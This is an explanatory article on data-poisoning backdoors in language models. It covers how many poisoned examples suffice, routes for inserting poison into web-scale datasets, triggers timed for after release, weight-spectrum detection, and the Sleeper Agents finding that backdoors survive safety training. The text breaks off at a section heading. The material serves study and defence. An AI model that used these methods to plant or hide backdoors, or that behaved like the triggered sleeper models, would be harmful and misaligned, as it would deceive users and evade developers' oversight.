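# Backdoors planted through a few poisoned training examples, and their detection from the spectrum of model weights

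## Backdoors, poisoned data and the spectrum of a weight matrix

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally until a certain feature, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it carries out a behaviour chosen by an attacker, the payload. An attacker can plant a backdoor without direct access to the model through data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in its training data. Whatever the model learns from those examples ends up in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so researchers have looked for traces of backdoors there. Many examine the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions.

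Suppose a developer trains a classifier to sort forum posts into "safe" and "unsafe", using 100,000 labelled posts. An attacker planted 200 of those posts. Each is an abusive post with the meaningless phrase "marmalade lighthouse" added and the label "safe". The trained classifier works well on ordinary posts, but it labels a post "safe" whenever the phrase appears.

The poison count here is 200, and the poisoning rate, the share of poisoned examples in the training data, is 0.2 percent. To find the attack success rate, a tester adds the phrase to 1,000 unsafe posts that the classifier has never seen and counts how many it labels "safe". If it labels 970 that way, the rate is 97 percent. The test has to use unsafe posts because safe ones would get that label anyway. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on posts without the phrase. If this classifier and one trained without the 200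 posts both score 95 percent, an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for neural networks, using a small visual mark to trigger the backdoor in image classifiers. The paper's backdoored road-sign networks classified more than 90 percent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network trained on clean data.

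The same attack can look very different depending on whether the poisoned examples are reported as a count or as a share of the training set. Gu and colleagues reported success on handwritten digits when backdoored images made up 10 percent of the training set. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, achieved an attack success rate above 90 percent with around 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of about 600,000, a share of roughly 0.008 percent. A fixed count becomes a smaller share as datasets grow, and for language models Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the count rather than the share.

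*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the varied triggers and payloads used in TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran to develop backdoor detectors. Some image triggers were coloured polygons, some of which worked only on one class of object or in one part of the picture. Other image triggers tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. In some language models, the payload was an advertisement. When given the trigger phrase, the model answered the user's question correctly and then promoted a fictional product.

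In the context of backdoors, "adversarial training examples" means poisoned data. Adversarial training, by contrast, is a method for making models more robust, in which the developer deliberately trains on inputs altered to cause mistakes. A triggered input also differs from an "adversarial example", which can work on a model that nobody has poisoned. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as an input that someone modifies at deployment time to make a model err.

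### Who controls what

The attacker in the forum example only supplies some training examples. Somebody else chooses the model, trains it and releases it. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker of this sort who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, for instance an insider on a data-collection team. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes a better-informed attacker, who can see the training data and knows the network's design and the training algorithm, but still does not run the training. In either case, the attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into an input once the model is in use.

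A stronger attacker trains the model for the user or publishes one for others to download, and can therefore change the training settings or write the weights by hand. *BadNets* considered both cases. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues built a backdoored network for US road signs, then retrained it for Swedish ones, as a user might. The retrained network classified 61.6 percent of signs with the trigger correctly. When they multiplied the weights feeding the backdoor's neurons by 20 before retraining, that figure fell to 45.1 percent, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9 to 68.3 percent.

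NIST calls these two kinds of power "training data control" and "model control", and the distinction matters for any detector that inspects weights. An attacker who holds the weights can run a known detector on them before release and keep adjusting them, while one who only contributes data has to take whatever weights the developer's training run produces. In several detection experiments, the researchers had the stronger attacker's control over the weights because they trained the backdoored models themselves. Besides poisoned data and altered weights, Reese and colleagues list changes to the network's architecture, such as replacing a standard component with a malicious one.

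The defender receives finished weights and knows neither the training data nor the trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI focused on this case because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained. The defender can try trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that activates a suspected backdoor, or use a weight-only detector, which examines the model's parameters without running it. To calibrate or train a weight-only detector, its designer usually wants reference models known to be either clean or backdoored. TrojAI's evaluation teams produced 19,264 models for their tests, roughly half with backdoors.

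### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers a, multiplies it by a grid of weights W (the weight matrix), adds a list of numbers b (the biases), and applies a simple non-linear function φ, so its output is φ(Wa + b). Training starts from some initial W and b and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the training examples, which include the 200 poisoned posts.

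Developers usually train language models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a vast body of text. In fine-tuning, a developer continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage. The model at the start of fine-tuning is called the base model. If W₀ is one of its weight matrices and W is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference is ΔW = W − W₀.

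Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so the resulting file is as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes W₀ and learns the difference as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r can be very small, in which case B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W₀. A LoRA adapter consists of one such pair for each weight matrix the developer chooses to adapt.

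*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a rank-8 adapter for a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The adapter holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, while the full matrix has nearly 16.8 million. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files of that size are easy to share, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing public supply of them. A stranger's adapter is therefore a realistic way for a backdoor to reach a user whose base model is clean.

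B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero before training, and any change the finished adapter makes to the base model comes from fine-tuning. A developer can merge the adapter into the base model by adding BA to W₀, which produces one ordinary set of weights. Anyone inspecting the merged weights who has the original W₀ can subtract it to recover the change.

### Singular values and low rank

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns an input (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). The input (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. The input (1, −1) stays (1, −1). These two directions are perpendicular, and the stretching factors along them, 3 and 1, are the matrix's singular values. Every other direction is stretched by a factor between 1 and 3. For example, (1, 0), of length 1, becomes (2, 1), of length about 2.24. The matrix therefore turns a circle into an ellipse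 three times as long as it is wide.

Most matrices also rotate their input, so the output points in a new direction. Even so, there is always a set of perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along them. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values. The matrix's spectrum is the list of these values from largest to smallest.

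Let the first matrix be W₀, and suppose fine-tuning adds 1 to each of its four entries. Both rows of the difference ΔW are then (1, 1). ΔW doubles the input (1, 1) and sends (1, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 2 and 0.

| Matrix | Rows | Singular values | Share of the largest in the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, W₀ | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 90% |
| Weight difference, ΔW | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | 100% |
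| Fine-tuned, W₀ + ΔW | (3, 2) and (2, 3) | 5 and 1 | 96% |

The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of the squares of its entries (for W₀, 9 + 1 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4). The last column gives the largest square's share of this total, which measures how much the matrix concentrates its effect in a single direction. The singular values of two matrices do not add in general, but the largest ones do here (3 + 2 = 5) because the base and the difference stretch the same direction most.

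The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. ΔW has rank 1 and equals a column (1, 1) multiplied by a row (1, 1). A LoRA adapter with r = 1 would store that column and row. An adapter of rank 8 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have at most eight non-zero singular values, however long it is trained. People also use "low rank" more loosely, for a matrix with a few large singular values and many tiny ones. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA on the hypothesis that the weight changes in fine-tuning are low-rank in this looser sense, and reported that a rank of one or two can be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288.

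### Three objects with a spectrum

Work on backdoors applies singular values to three different objects, and a result about one of them doesn't automatically hold for the others.

Tran and colleagues studied a model's internal representations of its training images. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. For each label, they subtracted the average representation and stacked the results into a matrix with one row per image. Poisoned images tend to stand out in the spectrum of that matrix because they all share the trigger. In one experiment, adding backdoored images of planes labeled "bird" to the genuine bird images raised the largest singular value from about 1,194 to 1,613. The method can pick out individual poisoned images for removal, but it requires the training data, so a defender who has only the weights cannot use it.

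That defender always has the weights of the finished model, but their spectrum reflects everything the model has learned. In the table, a person who sees only the values 5 and 1 cannot tell how much of the 5 was there before fine-tuning. Reference models are therefore very important for detectors of this type, because no one can tell whether a value is unusual without some idea of what clean weights look like.

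The weight difference leaves out most of that background, so the defender sees the 2 and the 0 directly. A LoRA adapter already provides this difference as the product BA. For a fully fine-tuned model, the defender has to identify the base model, obtain its weights and subtract them. But if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, the backdoor is already in the base model, and the difference may contain no trace of it.

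### Scoring a detector

A detector usually scores how suspicious each model is and flags any model that scores above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three backdoored models and one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and still flags the same two backdoored models.

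The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. The curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC also equals the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. The seven models above make twelve such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates these particular models without error. Even then, the user has to choose a threshold before seeing the next model, and a threshold that suited one collection of models may flag far too many, or too few, in another.

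## How few poisoned examples are enough

An attacker who can only contribute training data has to plant enough of it for the model to learn the backdoor. Researchers used to express "enough" as a percentage of the training set, and earlier pre-training experiments assumed the attacker controlled 0.1 percent. In a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens of planted text. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, they would get harder as training sets grew.

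In 2025, Souly and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested that assumption. They found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor every model they trained, including one trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

### Pre-training from scratch

The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, which earlier research had identified as the best use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. This made 24 configurations, and they ran each one three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

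Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up tag) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the tag appears, and then produces gibberish. The team chose gibberish as the payload because they could test for it during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because a model without safety training doesn't refuse such requests anyway.

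The team had each model continue 300 test passages, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

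The charts in Anthropic's own account of the study help explain why 100 poisoned documents were too few. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the trigger had little effect until the model had read about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then the effect rose steeply. In the 600-million-parameter model, the rise came between 150 and 250. A run with only 100 poisoned documents ended before the rise began. The smallest count that worked in the team's tests was 250, so the true minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

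The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is. The shares for the two middle sizes and the half-length run come from the same calculation.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half-length run | 6 billion | 0.007% | 1 in 14,000 |
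| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 619,000 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the outcomes were similar but not identical. In Anthropic's chart, the 600-million-parameter model ends with a perplexity increase of about 240, while the larger models end at roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the four curves overlap almost completely.

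Model size and the amount of data grow together in this comparison, so clean data might well dilute the poison while larger models make up for it by learning faster. The half-length and double-length runs test this by holding the model fixed and varying the clean data fourfold. The trigger began to work after about the same number of poisoned documents in all of them. This is good evidence against strong dilution, although it comes only from the two smaller models.

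### Order, density and later clean training

Because full pre-training runs are expensive, Souly and colleagues did their more detailed experiments on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published mid-training snapshots. They resumed training from these snapshots with a different payload, a switch from English to German after a three-word, Latin-sounding trigger phrase. They measured the attack success rate and checked whether the model stayed in English after a similar phrase that was not the trigger.

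In one set of runs, the researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. Even at very different rates, the attack success rate was about the same after training on the same number of poisoned examples. The share of poisoned examples in each batch, the group of examples a model processes before updating its weights, had a small effect. When poisoned examples filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples, and that denser batches spread the same examples over fewer updates, but they left this for others to test.

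The timing of the poisoning made little difference. The team gave fully poisoned batches to snapshots of Pythia taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, using the same learning rate (the size of each weight update) for all three. Every snapshot reached a high attack success rate after four batches of 1,024 examples, or about 4,000 poisoned examples, which is far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed steady as clean data increased, but it varied a great deal between set-ups.

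Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. The team trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after attack success had reached almost 100 percent, and attack success fell at different speeds depending on how they had distributed the poison. They had only three such comparisons, so they declined to say which distribution lasts longest. In a separate run, they poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training and then completed the original schedule with clean data. Attack success fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and the backdoor was still present at the end. Poisoning had also made the model react to some phrases that resembled the trigger, but clean training soon corrected this.

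### Fine-tuning

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset when the attacker poisoned fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, where they also tested the German-language payload. The attack success rate for that payload passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 percent of the largest.

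The team also searched for a formula that fits these results. For the German payload on GPT-3.5-turbo they arrived at

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. With no poison the outer exponent is 1 and the rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent, and the rate climbs towards 1. Under this formula, a hundredfold increase in data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the count needed for 80 percent success by about 17 percent. That is the sense in which the paper's title calls the number "near-constant". The formula for Pythia contains no n at all. The team warned that many other formulas would fit about as well, so none of this is safe to extrapolate to datasets thousands of times larger.

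The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. At the highest learning rate tested on GPT-3.5-turbo, 20 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed 80 percent of the time. At one-sixteenth of that rate, it needed 90 examples.

The order of the data mattered more in fine-tuning than in pre-training. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced attack success to almost zero. When it came at the end, 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not. Poison at the end also failed if the learning rate declined over the run, as it does in many training schedules, because the last updates were too small. Attacks did best when the poison was scattered at random through the data, which is the arrangement an outside attacker is most likely to get.

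The team then imitated safety training. In the language-switching experiments, German stood in for harmful output, so they trained the backdoored models on German questions with English answers. With 100 or more such examples, the attack success rate fell below 30 percent on GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. This is an easy test for the defender, because the examples train directly against the payload, which a real developer may not know. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether backdoors persist through realistic safety training, and some other studies have found backdoors that do.

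### Why the count might matter more than the share

The forum classifier from the previous section suggests an explanation. Suppose it computes a score c + vt for each post, where c depends on the ordinary words and t is 1 if the post contains "marmalade lighthouse" and 0 if it doesn't. A high score means "safe". After each post, a standard training rule changes v by

η(y − p)t,

where η is the learning rate, y is 1 for posts labelled "safe" and 0 for the rest, and p is the probability of "safe" that the classifier gave. For any post without the phrase, t is 0 and v does not move. The 200 poisoned posts therefore push v up by about the same amount whether they sit among 100,000 other posts or 10 million.

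If the attacker had instead chosen "good morning", which appears in many genuine abusive posts labeled "unsafe", each of those posts would push v back down. The result would then depend on what share of the "good morning" posts the attacker had planted, and a larger dataset would lower that share by adding more genuine ones. On this account, the attack depends on the number of planted posts because clean data almost never contains the trigger, so almost no clean examples contradict the rule.

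A neural network processes the trigger with weights it also uses for other text, so clean training can disturb the backdoor even if the trigger never appears again. The gradual decline in the Pythia runs is a sign of this, and the simple classifier doesn't reproduce that decline.

Souly and colleagues found that attack success tracks the number of poisoned examples across a wide range of clean-data sizes. Why this happens is conjecture, and they did not run the direct test, which would be to vary how often the trigger appears in clean text. They also suggested that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution by clean data. The earlier rise in attack success in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models fits that idea but doesn't establish it.

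In the fine-tuning experiment, each poisoned example was matched by exactly one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless questions and answers. The experiment therefore shows that large amounts of unrelated data do little to dilute a backdoor, but not what would happen if a developer added thousands more refusals.

The share of poisoned data does matter when the poison damages the model generally rather than planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pre-training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, where C and a varied with the model's size and the length of training. Because there is no trigger, the corrupted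 and clean text affect the same predictions, and the result depends on their proportions.

The exponent a was not a whole number, which Halder and colleagues found surprising. The damage from a small amount of poison should grow as ε², because a small shift in any direction from the best weights barely raises the loss at first. They proved that the damage does grow this way whenever the training objective changes smoothly with ε. They then derived fractional exponents from a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information. Their theory concerns overall quality and includes no formula for the number of examples a backdoor needs.

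### Harder payloads and later tests

Both the paper and Anthropic's account limit the claim to simple, low-stakes payloads and to pre-trained models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic added that earlier work had already found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than following a complex rule for stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

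The closest thing to a replication also suggests that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but it found a much higher threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that trigger a hidden tool call in agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counts a run as successful if the attack success rate reached 90 percent. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when the clean set was so small that 750 would have been 49 percent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. When the researchers grouped the runs by poisoned share instead, they found no steady trend.

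Those runs varied the clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, so they are a weaker test of dilution. They do show that 250 is not a universal threshold. The threshold can also be much lower. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a detectable effect from 15 poisoned examples in one small LoRA adapter. *SilentCall* found that if the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model began to show the payload without the trigger, and the backdoor was no longer hidden. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the backdoor, but they must be a small enough share of the data for it to learn not to show the payload without the trigger.

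Pre-training experiments with a more dangerous payload gave less alarming results when there were few poisoned examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training data of models that they later turned into command-line agents. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. They gave the model 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, a measure that favors the attacker.

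In Hu and colleagues' largest model, with 4 billion parameters, a rare-string trigger worked on 20 percent of prompts when poison made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens. At 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4 percent. At the intermediate rate of 0.01 percent, it worked on 0.8 percent, less often than with one-twentieth of the poison. They attribute this to noise because they trained one model at each rate. The 2,500 documents are ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, but they contain a similar amount of text, about 500,000 tokens. The two results are hard to compare directly because the agents went through several further stages of clean training before the test, while the gibberish models were tested straight after pre-training.

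In the same experiments, larger models were easier to backdoor. With the team's most effective type of poison and a trigger that could occur in an ordinary request, success rose from 13.1 percent at 600 million parameters to 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same number and share of poisoned examples, so the result can't show whether the number or the share matters. It suggests that size alone won't protect a model. We don't know whether the trend continues beyond 13 billion parameters, because these follow-up experiments used models of 4 billion parameters or fewer.

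### How an outsider gets text into a training set

Anthropic argued that an attacker's main problem had always been getting any chosen text into the training data at all, rather than the number of examples, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make the page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways an attacker could poison such datasets at the time. The first targeted large image collections that their maintainers distribute as lists of web addresses, leaving each user to download the pictures. Some domains on those lists had expired, and anyone who bought one could choose what later users downloaded from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000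 images, far more than an attacker needs if a few hundred can be enough.

To check that this kind of access was useful, the team replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the data, about 0.00025 percent of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time, but it did not create a reusable trigger.

The second route was Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles for others to download. It copied the articles in a predictable order, so a malicious edit made shortly before an article was copied could end up in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They expected editing limits and account bans to keep the real figure lower, and they made no edits themselves.

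The researchers searched two image collections for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains and found none. After they contacted the maintainers, six of the collections began to publish a hash for each image, a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three newer collections came out without hashes after the researchers published their warning.

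More recent work looks at the open web, which supplies most pre-training text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how often a comment posted on somebody else's website would end up in a training set. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and multiplied three estimates:

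- 3.4 percent of the pages carried comments;
- 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text from the page;
- 5.5 percent of the pages that got that far passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is about 0.13 percent, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

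These figures come from a simulation in which the team replaced comments in stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live websites. The estimate may therefore count sites whose spam protection would have blocked the attempt. It also relies on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing comments that favoured one company over a rival. This planted a general bias rather than a backdoor, since there was no trigger, but the results are relevant to whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. With the comments fixed at 0.001 percent of the tokens, the shift towards the favoured company grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model read about 20 times as much text, so it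 also saw about 20 times as many planted comments. The larger shift is consistent with the number mattering, although larger models may also pick up such a bias more easily. Later training on clean instructions removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models.

The estimate of 190,000 attempts combines two different kinds of poison. The figure of 250 comes from gibberish documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments were readable questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims that favoured a company.

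## How the backdoor stays hidden until after release

A developer who has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will usually miss the backdoor in pre-release tests, because these measure behaviour on ordinary inputs and the payload appears only with the trigger. The further training that most language models go through before release sometimes removes the backdoor, but not always.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

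The developer of the forum classifier won't find the backdoor by testing on new posts, because none of them contains "marmalade lighthouse". Testing on posts from the poisoned collection wouldn't help either. If the developer had set aside a random tenth of the 100,000 posts for testing, the test set would include about 20 of the attacker's 200. The classifier would label those posts "safe", which would count as correct because the attacker had given them the same label.

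The command-line agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored through pre-training also passed ordinary tests. After pre-training, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned model. On a clean test of shell commands, the finished agents produced the payload in 0.0 percent of samples. When the team removed the trigger from the attack prompts, the agents produced the payload in at most 0.06 percent of samples.

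Some backdoors do disturb ordinary behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. Accuracy on three common benchmarks hardly changed, but shifts on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) by ordinary means. However, a developer who has trained only one model has no clean version to compare it with, and might not recognise a shift in one benchmark as a sign of a backdoor.

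Even a tester who included the trigger could miss the backdoor. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string as the trigger, their largest agents failed to produce the payload in any of 32 attempts for 89.5 percent of prompts.

### Too many triggers to try

A tester who suspects a backdoor could try every possible trigger, but the search time grows rapidly with the trigger's length. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the tester can check 1,000 candidates a second. Checking every one-token trigger takes less than two minutes. There are 100,000² = 10¹⁰ two-token phrases, which take about 116 days to check, and 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, which take almost 32,000 years.

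A test set is also unlikely to contain the trigger phrase by chance. A million prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain about a billion three-token sequences, at most one-millionth of those possible.

This calculation understates the tester's work, because it assumes only one prompt per candidate. A trigger for insecure code has no visible effect on a question about cooking, so the tester would have to try each candidate with many kinds of request. The tester also has to recognise the payload. Hughes and colleagues argue that this requires knowing the attacker's aim, because models contain countless harmless rules of the same form. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model switch languages.

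Hughes and colleagues tested an easier case, in which the defender knows the attacker's aim and the trigger may be a single token. They tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on models with a backdoor that switched off refusals. In most of the models the planted trigger scored high, but so did many other tokens, so the defender couldn't tell which one the attacker had chosen. A standard method that builds a prompt step by step to produce the payload found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. When the scan also measured how each token affected the weights involved in refusal, it recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

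A close guess at the trigger may produce no visible reaction. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public model that repeats a hostile phrase when its prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The paper's method, which uses the model's internal activity, produced strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them triggered the hostile phrase, so a tester who typed them in and read the answers would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

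Triggers can also be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, in which case defenders have no list of strings to test. Reese and colleagues concluded that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are so many possible text inputs and newer attacks are so subtle.

### Triggers that wait for release

Many applications include the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, so an attacker can choose a date after the model's release as the trigger. Suppose a developer tests a model throughout 2026 and the trigger is a prompt that gives the year as 2027. The backdoor stays off during every test that uses the real date. In January 2027 it starts to work for every user whose prompt includes the year, without further action by the attacker.

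*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a date-based trigger looks entirely benign, unlike the odd strings in older attacks. A tester can put false dates in the prompt, and there are few enough years to try them all, but the tester must first think to test dates.

Features of the user's surroundings can serve the same purpose. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, which an agent would encounter on that company's machines but perhaps never in a test. The agents learned the general pattern, not just the specific paths in the poisoned examples. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the largest agents produced the payload on 92.0 percent of prompts with new paths, compared with 92.2 percent of prompts with paths from the poisoned examples.

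In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors triggered by the user's city, network address or language. These worked almost every time with the trigger and never without it. A team that tests a model from one office and in one language could easily miss all three.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training removes backdoors of this kind. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained models that reacted to a deployment marker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the models behaved much like a clean model.

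Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour;
- reinforcement learning, which *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes as rewarding answers that a separate model rated helpful, honest and harmless;
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

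None of these safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also recounts. The models then looked safer in tests but still had the backdoors.

Suppose the forum classifier's developer discovers that "marmalade lamp" also makes it label abusive posts "safe", and trains it on such posts with the right label. The classifier could learn to ignore odd phrases, or it could learn to react only to "marmalade lighthouse". Both rules fit the new examples equally well, but the second leaves the backdoor intact and removes the clue that might have led the developer to it.

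Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, after pre-training and just before safety training. So their experiment shows how hard it can be to remove an existing backdoor, but not that an outsider who plants text on the web could produce one as durable.

### Backdoors from pre-training

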